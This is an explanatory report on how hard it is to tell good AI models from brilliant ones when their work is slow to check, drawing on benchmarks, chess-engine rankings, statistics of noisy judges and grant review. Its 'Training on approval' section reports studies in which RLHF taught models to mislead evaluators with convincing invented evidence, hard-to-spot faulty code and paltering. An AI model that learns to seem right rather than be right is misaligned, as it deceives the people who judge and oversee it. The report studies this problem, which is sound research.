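# Telling good AI models from brilliant ones when their work is slow to check

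## Outputs that are slow to check, and what "good" and "brilliant" mean here

People compare AI models by giving them the same work and assessing the results. If the work is arithmetic, anyone with a calculator can check each answer in a second and see which model gets more right. Checking a forty-page research report may take an expert a day or more. The report can cite real papers and reach a sensible-sounding conclusion but still rely on one bad choice of data, such as a staff survey that missed everyone who had already resigned. A reader who overlooks that choice will rate the report as highly as a sound one.

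Work is hard to check when neither a person nor a program can establish its quality quickly and cheaply. The judge is the person, panel, program or other AI model that assesses the work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models.

Agreement is how closely independent judges' assessments of the same outputs match. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality and not from noise, so it falls if a judge gives the same report 6 on Monday and 8 on Friday. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Two examiners who mark essays by length will agree almost perfectly, but their marks will have poor validity. Every test has a ceiling, a level above which it no longer registers improvement. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no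 longer separates them. Judges may have ceilings too, if they cannot recognise work better than their own.

### What makes checking slow

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that checking a piece of work can take far more or far less time and effort than producing it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

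A sudoku is therefore at the easy end of the scale. Where a code patch falls depends on the project's automated tests. If they are thorough, a program can check the patch in seconds, but if there are none, a programmer must read the code and work out what it does, which can take as long as writing it. Wei describes writing tests as improving the asymmetry through work done in advance, and an answer key does the same for a maths contest. Someone still has to write the tests, and they catch only the faults that person thought of.

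A literature review is among the harder outputs to check. A checker can open each cited paper, but the worst fault in a review is often a paper it leaves out, and finding that paper means searching the literature again. A five-year plan is harder still. A model can draft one in minutes, but the evidence of whether it was any good arrives over five years, and luck also affects the results.

The costs of checking are of four kinds, and these tasks carry them in different proportions.

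| Task | Reading time | Expertise | Rerunning the work | Waiting for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Seconds | The rules | None | None |
| Code patch | Minutes to hours | A programmer who knows the project | Running the tests, if there are any | Little, unless faults appear only in use |
| Literature review | Hours | A specialist in the field | Repeating part of the search | Little |
| Five-year plan | Hours | Often several fields at once | Redoing the forecasts and budgets | Up to five years |

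Money can buy reading time and expertise, and enough computing power often makes a rerun possible, but nothing shortens the wait for a five-year result. For a related reason, the forum essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single natural category. One of its readers replied that work that is merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than the rest. For some work, competent people disagree about what a good result would look like, and a longer, more expensive check may not settle the disagreement.

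### Good, brilliant, and three ways to be better

In this report, an output is good if a competent professional in the field would accept it, which is a demanding standard. *Our latest work*, a running list of publications by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a test from November 2026 that used a similar standard. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its "employee standard", including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

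An output is brilliant here if its merit goes well beyond that standard, often through an idea few professionals would have had. A literature review is good if it covers the right papers and reports them accurately. It may be brilliant if it shows that researchers in two fields have been measuring the same quantity under different names, with conflicting results. A judge checks for good work mostly by looking for faults, and can list most of the likely ones beforehand. Brilliance is harder to check for because nobody can list the brilliant ideas in advance, and an unfamiliar idea can look like a mistake on a quick reading.

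A model can also be better than another without being brilliant at anything. Suppose a firm commissions market reports from model A. On 90% of assignments, A writes a sound report, which a careful judge scores 7 out of 10. On 5%, it makes a serious error, such as inventing a sales figure, and the report scores 0. The remaining 5% need an idea that A never produces, so those reports also score 0. A's average score is 6.3. Three rivals each improve on A in only one respect.

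| Model | Difference from A | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| B | Sound reports earn 7.5 instead of 7 | 6.75 |
| C | Serious errors on 1% of assignments instead of 5% | 6.58 |
| D | Sound reports on the 5% of assignments that defeat A | 6.65 |

B has the highest average mark and C the lowest, but a firm that has just lost a client over an invented figure would probably prefer C.

To see B's advantage, judges have to tell a 7 from a 7.5 repeatedly on ordinary work. To see C's advantage, they have to read many reports and check them closely. In a sample of twenty reports, A has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of making no serious error. Even when there are errors, a judge who never rechecks the figures will give the faulty reports a 7 like the others, and A and C will have the same average score.

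Testing for D's advantage requires different tasks. Twenty assignments drawn at random will also include none of the hard kind about 36% of the time, so it is better to search for assignments that A fails at every attempt, then check whether D succeeds at any of them. A yes or no is enough for each result, but the tasks are difficult to find.

### The old recipe for benchmarks

For years, benchmark builders mostly avoided these problems by choosing work that is quick to check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design: the tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, a human expert needs at most several hours, and experts still do better than the models. Short, easily graded tasks kept a benchmark cheap to run on every new model, and the experts' lead left room for scores to rise.

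In May 2026 Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete, because models had saturated many of the science, mathematics and coding benchmarks that followed it. Epoch advised giving up at least one ingredient. Testers can go beyond text, where it is still easy to find tasks that models do badly on. For example, Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. Testers can also set much longer tasks, set tasks beyond any expert, such as open mathematics problems, or accept outputs that are hard to grade, as most professional work is. Epoch thinks all four directions are promising, though each benchmark would take more time and money.

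Wei offers a reason why the recipe was bound to stop working. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method needs a fast automatic check, so the features that make a task convenient as a test (agreed answers, quick checks, many checks at once, little noise) also make it easy to train on. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade had these features. Wei calls the general claim "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

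The mechanism is believable, but the record of solved benchmarks supports it less than it appears to. Few benchmarks test hard-to-check work, so we have no comparable record of how fast models improved at it.

### GPQA and ARC-AGI-3

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, followed the recipe closely and stayed hard for models unusually long. Its Diamond subset has 198 multiple-choice science questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI. GPQA dates from the end of 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, estimates that models saturated it only in the winter of 2025, two years later. He credits the effort that went into making it. Many experts reviewed each question and tried questions from one another's fields, which confirmed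 that the chemistry questions really were hard for physicists. GPQA outlasted some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks, which stopped being hard for models as soon as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out.

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models. In its table of 1 September 2026, the top ten models scored between 93.18% and 95.45%, a gap of four or five questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, is first, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5 is two points behind.

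Even before the scores bunched together, people disagreed about what they meant. On the same Epoch AI podcast, the research engineer Tom Adamczewski said the economic effects of models that solve GPQA have been much smaller than Adamczewski would have expected from a description of those models in 2020. Burnham answered that a high score shows a model can answer self-contained questions like those in the test, and that people should infer little else from it. That is fair to GPQA, but it gives a buyer of forty-page reports little basis for judging models.

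Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose towards the maximum much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March. It has 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the scorer divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%.

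When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model scored 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader on GPQA, scored 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. By mid-November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had models above 97%. Claude Opus 5 was within about two points of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on GPQA, but scored about 75 times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

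Those near-perfect scores depend on the test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model reached 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. It reached 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Each score therefore measures a model together with its settings. Which settings give the more valid score depends on whether the goal is to compare models under equal conditions or to learn how well each works as its developer sells it.

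The two setups also show a ceiling in the scores unusually clearly. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but all six fell between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted software, where maximum effort scored slightly below "high". The scoring rule also stops giving extra credit once a model is 1.15 times as efficient as the human baseline. ARC Prize therefore had to go back to the action counts to find that, with the adapted software, Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline on average.

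Scores near zero were no more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a confident but wrong theory of a game, while GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but failed to commit to it. The scores didn't show this difference, which would be useful to anyone trying to improve either model.

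High scores can also come from practice on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, working on a puzzle from one of the benchmark's two previous versions, used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model, and made the new version's private games deliberately unlike the public ones. Its official leaderboard also excludes systems built specially for the benchmark. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one such system, which runs offline on an open-source model and a single graphics processor. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition, so by December someone willing to engineer for the test could get a high score without a leading company's model.

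ARC Prize does not think saturation proves human-level general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A program can tell at once whether a player has won, but no program can tell at once whether the research report has succeeded.

### Who needs to tell the difference

Buyers need to tell good models from brilliant ones because prices vary far more than scores. In the Vals AI table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores a point higher on GPQA than Claude Fable 5.1 at about a thirteenth of the price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Fable may well be worth the extra money on long and difficult work, but buyers can't tell that from GPQA scores. Researchers who track progress need to tell the models apart for broader purposes. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists questions about AI's economic impact and what drives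 its capabilities.

For developers and governments, this is a safety matter, because decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it depend on what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a more capable successor could not score higher. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reported that many leading models were becoming too capable for existing cybersecurity benchmarks and that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require buying details of software flaws that nobody has yet made public, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments are also bidding.

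## Whether a judge can rank work better than their own

When models reach the ceiling of a benchmark, testers can look for harder tasks, but these don't help if the limit is the judge's ability. Someone who can't tell an outstanding market report from a sound one will have the same trouble with a report on a more difficult market. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he thinks people have this problem with any model smarter than they are, and that progress could therefore seem to have stopped when it hasn't.

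### The plateau argument

Goedecke compares judging AI models to judging people in conversation. You can tell when someone is less intelligent than you, because they miss your points, get confused and contradict themselves. You see no errors of this kind when you talk to someone more intelligent. They may confuse you, but so do people who talk nonsense, and a clever person who speaks at your level won't confuse you at all. So if AI models improved at a steady rate, users would notice rapid progress for as long as the models made mistakes the users could spot. Once the models became more intelligent than the users, progress would seem to stop.

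Goedecke illustrates this with chess, imagining that nobody could objectively measure skill at the game. He is not a strong player and would lose to the chess programs of the early 1980s. He would have been impressed as programs went from laughably bad to beating him every time. After that he would have concluded that they had stopped improving, even though modern programs are rated about twice as high as those from the 1980s.

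The example depends heavily on the lack of an objective measure. In real chess, a beginner can make two programs play each other and see which one wins. The thought experiment therefore describes a judge who has only an impression to go on, and it leaves open how often judges of AI work are in that position. The argument also cannot establish that models are still improving, since a real plateau would feel the same. Goedecke admits that it is easy to find cases where strong models fail. He claims only that we should expect a feeling of stagnation whether or not models are improving.

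Goedecke's real example is OpenAI's GPT-5. The mood at its launch in August 2025 was very negative, but three months later he preferred its derivative, GPT-5-Codex, for agentic coding, in which a model works in a loop with software tools. It was slower than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in his experience it solved more hard problems correctly. He says it takes months to find this out because you have to work on a problem yourself to judge whether the model's solution is good.

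Quicker tests had revealed little. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that showed visitors unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-5 and its predecessor. The early results that visitors posted were almost evenly split. But the site used the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, and a single reply gives a model little chance to show that it can finish a hard programming job. People may therefore have been slow to recognise GPT-5 more because of the tasks they saw than because of their limits as judges. Goedecke eventually recognised the better model by watching which problems it solved.

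Psychological research on how well people judge others' ability supports Goedecke only in part. In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) reviewed research on what he calls the flawed evaluator problem, which is that people who judge expertise often have flawed expertise themselves. He concluded that most people fail to recognise incompetence in themselves, and genius and superior ideas in others. Asking more people may not help, because the crowd will outvote the few who can identify the best idea.

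A more recent experiment found a much weaker effect. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people one-minute videos of 50 others and asked them to rate each person's intelligence, which the researchers had tested. More intelligent raters were more accurate. But according to a forum summary of the study, *The good judge of intelligence*, no trait of the raters had a correlation with accuracy above 0.23, so a rater's own intelligence accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. If people could not recognize intelligence above their own level, we would expect a much stronger link, although the study did not test that directly. The accurate raters relied on how clearly people spoke and on the vocabulary and content of their speech. Clear speech and a large vocabulary do little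 to distinguish AI models, since all the leading models have both.

### Karpathy's poll

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted five humorous prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, and asked people to vote for the better answer. He promised to reveal after eight hours which model was which, according to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 won only the first question, with 56% of the votes, and received 43% on the second and 35% on the third.

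 TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) reports that Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 on all five, and put the difference down to "high taste".

Some people agreed that the voters lacked taste. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On GPT-4.5*, said that ranking models by their writing requires recognising good writing, which many people are not good at. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less sure. He had sided with GPT-4 on three of the five questions, each time because both answers were bad and GPT-4's seemed slightly less so. He also warned that "taste" can become circular if it only means whatever people with taste prefer.

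His experience suggests another reading, that the answers were nearly alike and both weak. OpenAI's own tests also found only a modest difference. Testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the type of query (*Introducing GPT-4.5*). But similar answers to a few prompts don't prove that two models are equally able. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison quotes Karpathy recalling a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and found that they existed but were hard to find.

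The poll can't show which reading is right, because it recorded nothing about the voters. Professional comedy writers should agree with one another and with Karpathy if taste was the problem, but split as the voters did if the answers were nearly alike. The votes do fit badly with the plateau argument, though. Judges who can't see a difference should divide about evenly, but on the third question almost two thirds chose the older model, GPT-4, so they apparently saw a difference and preferred its answer.

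### A weak chess program ranks the champions

The main objection to Goedecke is that recognising quality is easier than producing it. Wei pointed out that checking work often takes less effort than doing it, and people who could never write a good joke can still recognise one. Chess allows an unusually clean test of this objection, because researchers have used a weaker player to rank stronger ones.

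In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world chess champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, to find the strongest. They ran the chess program Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from the champions' championship matches. In each position, Crafty searched twelve half-moves ahead and gave a value, in pawns, to the champion's move and to the best move it could find. They counted the difference as the champion's error, and José Raúl Capablanca ranked first with the lowest average error. Capablanca tended to play simple positions, in which mistakes are rarer. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

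Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than that of some of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured only who played most like Crafty. By this standard Crafty would be perfect, and programs stronger than Crafty would tend to be ranked in reverse order, because the stronger they are, the less they play like it. Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, also found brilliant moves that Crafty had counted as errors. Crafty scored a rook capture by Bobby Fischer as a 0.41-pawn error, though it was the only clear way to win. It scored a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top twenty moves.

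Guid and Bratko answered similar objections with a small calculation, in a letter printed below Riis's review. Suppose a player finds the best move in a share *p* of positions, the program finds it in a share *c*, and each position also has *n* inferior moves, which players and program choose at random when they go wrong. The program gives a player credit when both find the best move, or when both happen to make the same mistake. The player's measured score is then

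*p′* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) / *n*

If a program that is right 70% of the time judges positions with one best move and ten inferior ones, players who find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are too low, but they still rank the players correctly. The third player, who is as strong as the program, gets no special advantage.

The formula implies that the program ranks the players in the right order whenever *c* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), so with eleven moves to choose from, it only has to do better than a random guess. But a weak judge needs far more positions. The 70% program shrinks the measured gap between the top two players from ten points to 6.7, and needs about four times as many positions as a perfect judge to tell them apart as reliably. A program that is right 10% of the time shrinks the gap to a tenth of a point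 and needs about 7,000 times as many.

All this assumes that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the players' mistakes. Suppose instead that 70% of positions are easy and everyone finds the best move in them. In the other 30%, the best move is too deep for the program, which always picks the same tempting but inferior move. The better players sometimes find the deep move. When they don't, they play the tempting one, and the program gives them credit for it.

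| Player's true share of best moves | Measured share, independent mistakes | Measured share, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% | 80% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 100% |

With shared mistakes, the ranking is exactly backwards, as Riis's objection implies, and more positions would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Guid and Bratko went on to investigate empirically whether real chess is closer to the middle column or the last one.

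*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports two tests of whether a chess program's strength changes how it ranks champions. The first weakened the program Crafty by making it search as little as two half-moves ahead. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores stood well apart from the others, kept their places at every search depth. The second used three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, and those three champions again stayed in the same order. Rybka 3's full ranking closely resembled Crafty's.

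There were two notable exceptions. Crafty had ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, but Rybka 3 reversed them, and it also rated Fischer's play significantly better than Crafty had. Riis had defended brilliant moves by Kasparov and Fischer, and both players did better under the stronger program, as you would expect from Riis's argument. However, these are only two players, and Karpov's and Kasparov's scores were close. Crafty got the broad order right but probably undervalued some of the most original play.

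The programs' agreement also doesn't prove that they measured the right thing, since they could all favour players who keep their games simple. Still, the study is good evidence that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the people it ranks. The ranking worked because errors could average out over thousands of moves, most of Crafty's mistakes had little to do with who was playing, and everyone knew what the players were trying to do. A research report, by contrast, has perhaps a dozen important decisions, and its readers may not agree on what it is for.

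### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play so early. Expert commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1. Professionals came to regard the move as brilliant.

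Averaging over many moves would not have helped these judges. They knew the game far better than most people and agreed on its goal, but the move looked wrong to them because they knew how good players play. They changed their minds because of the result and because they could study how the stone had affected later play. The analysis mattered as well as the result, since a game has many moves and winning it does not prove that every one was good.

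Judges should not reward moves for being strange, because most moves that look like mistakes to a professional are mistakes. We remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it was an exception. A judge who marks down everything odd will usually be right but will miss the rare brilliant idea. If that idea is in a literature review, there may be no final score to correct the judge, as there is in Go, and the review will get a lower mark than a conventional one.

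### Training on approval

In the examples so far, nobody was trying to please the judge. Champions play to beat their opponents, however Crafty scores their moves. Many AI models, by contrast, are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. An output can earn a high rating by being right or by looking right. If the raters cannot tell the difference, training will reinforce both.

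*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human judges. The researchers applied RLHF to two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training on 250 tasks of each kind. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run tests. The judges did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

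Wen and colleagues tried two sources of ratings for the question-answering model: earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. On programming tasks, they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Training | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
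|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With task-specific ratings, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were no less diligent with the trained models' programs, on which they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

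Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Goedecke's argument depends on our at least being able to recognise weaker work by its errors, but here training removed the visible signs of error while leaving most of the errors in place.

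When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed ratings seem to have been the cause. The experiment is two years old, and its models were tiny by current standards. The evaluators also lacked time more than ability, since the correct answers came from people who could read the same passages without a time limit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an expert who has a whole day to check a report. But it shows that a judge who was fairly reliable before a model was trained on their ratings can become much less reliable afterwards.

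*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made assistants more prone to misleading speech, particularly paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Fact-checking each sentence will not catch paltering. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs behaved much worse, and some made up facts. Giving the models explicit guidance on strategy, starting from a stronger model and including good conduct in the reward partly fixed the problem and also made them more persuasive.

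People can also prefer less helpful advice without any such training. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. Users' favorite style did not make them significantly more accurate, and the style that improved their accuracy most ranked third in their preferences.

### When a weaker judge can learn who is better

If impressions are unreliable, a judge could instead keep track of who turns out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. Some advisers were instructed to argue for the correct answer every time, and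 others for the wrong one.

Jones and colleagues found that participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded participants 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, with no reliable difference between the two. Participants who could not answer the questions themselves could still rank the advisers, but only when they were told the correct answers afterwards.

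In the chess example, averaging fails when a judge shares a weaker player's blind spots, because a thousand more opinions from that judge will repeat the same mistake. A few results can expose it. Results also vindicated move 37 and persuaded Goedecke about GPT-5-Codex. But the results of a five-year plan arrive too late to be much use in choosing a model.

A weaker judge can rank stronger work without seeing results if there are many separate decisions to assess, people agree on what the work is meant to achieve, and the judge's mistakes don't systematically favour one side. The last condition is the hardest to meet. It fails when one model's advantage lies in ideas that the judge takes for errors, or when one model has had more training than the other in pleasing such judges.

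Testers can check whether a judge is too weak to rank the work by repeating the ranking with judges of different strength, as Guid and Bratko did. If a novice, a competent professional and a leading specialist all put model A above model B, the novice's opinion is probably good enough for that comparison. If B rises as the judges get better, as Fischer did when Rybka replaced Crafty, the weaker judges are probably missing something. The same check applies when weaker AI models judge stronger ones. It cannot reveal a mistake that even the best available judge makes. In Go, for example, AlphaGo's move 37 puzzled the best judges in March 2016.

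## Why differences among strong outputs get lost in noise

Even judges who know the field well, favour neither model and don't mistake brilliant ideas for errors will disagree, if only because one is tired or another cares more about sound data than clear argument. This noise matters most when all the outputs are strong.

### Restriction of range

Treat each mark as the output's true quality plus a random error. Then

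reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far values typically lie from their average. Suppose a judge's errors have an SD of 0.75 points on a ten-point scale. In a mixed pile of reports whose true quality has an SD of 1 point, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5625), or 0.64. If we remove the weaker reports, so that the true quality of the rest has an SD of only 0.3, reliability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.5625), or about 0.14, even though the judge is as careful as before.

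Statisticians call this restriction of range. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the judge will put two random reports from the mixed pile in the right order about 80% of the time. For two of the strong reports, this falls to 62%, where guessing would get 50%. High marks are also weaker evidence of quality among strong reports. If the judge scores a strong report one point above the average strong report, the best estimate is that it is 0.14 points better than that average.

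Averaging the marks of several independent judges reduces the noise, and about eleven judges would bring reliability among the strong reports back to 0.64. Testers who only want to compare two models can instead average over many reports, but noise multiplies the number of reports they need by 1 / reliability. If the two models' strong reports differ by 0.3 points on average, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 reports from each model with an error-free judge, and about 114 with this one. A gap half as large requires four times as many.

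*Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* (Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan, 2008) makes a similar calculation for research grants. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of one point, four reviewers are enough to estimate an application's average score to within a point, but estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 384. The researchers took the standard deviation from an exercise in which undergraduates scored ideas for short films from 1 to 5. Five of the ideas ended with averages between 3.46 and 3.64, and their order kept changing as the researchers added reviewers. One started near the bottom and settled in first place only after 25 reviewers.

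### Judges who miss most flaws

The same problem affects judges who only decide whether a report has a serious flaw. Suppose 20% of model A's reports and 5% of model B's have one. A perfect judge would need about 73 reports from each model to have the same 80% chance of detecting this gap at the same 5% significance level.

Now suppose the judge catches 30% of the flawed reports and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 10% of A's reports (6% rightly and 4% wrongly) and 6.25% of B's. The gap has shrunk to 3.75 points, and detecting it takes about 830 reports from each model. If each report takes a day to check, checking them all is more than seven years of work for one expert.

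To see where the shrinkage comes from, let *p* be the share of a model's reports that are flawed, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

share flagged = *d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *p*

When we subtract one model's share from the other's, the *f* at the front cancels, which leaves

measured gap = (*d* − *f*) × true gap

The shrinkage factor is therefore the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relationship for AI judges.

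| Flaws caught | Sound reports wrongly flagged | Measured gap (points) | Reports needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15 | 73 |
| 60% | 5% | 8.25 | 238 |
| 30% | 0% | 4.5 | 276 |
| 30% | 5% | 3.75 | 830 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.25 | 1,982 |

Eliminating false alarms helps almost as much as doubling the detection rate. When flaws are rare, most of the reports the judge flags are sound, and these false alarms hide the difference between the models.

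A detection rate of 30% is realistic. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to each of three published trial reports and sent them to its reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors per report, or 29%. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, about 95% of them would notice at least one of the nine. But if a report had only one serious flaw, as we might expect from a strong model, they would usually miss it. Some AI judges do worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge monitoring a company's AI agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, it reported no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

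Testers who know both error rates can calculate the true share of flawed reports, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share flagged and divide by the shrinkage factor. In the example, this gives the true shares, 20% and 5%. But dividing by 0.25 makes both the gap and the random error four times as large, so testers need as many reports as they would without the correction.

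The correction can also make the wrong model look better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can happen when a judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose B's sound reports are more original than A's, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them, compared with 5% of A's. The judge then flags 11% of B's reports and 10% of A's. If testers correct both figures with the 5% rate, they will conclude that 24% of B's reports are flawed, against 20% of A's.

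### Reviewers of strong grant applications

Research funders have long had to choose among strong proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, all of which the NIH had funded. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the researchers regarded the applications funded straight away as excellent and those funded only after revision as good.

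University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better, either in their scores or in their written comments. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications with more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how much a given number of weaknesses lowered the score.

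Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree more, but it did not bring different panels into agreement. The team's slides for the NIH, Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels reviewing the same applications.

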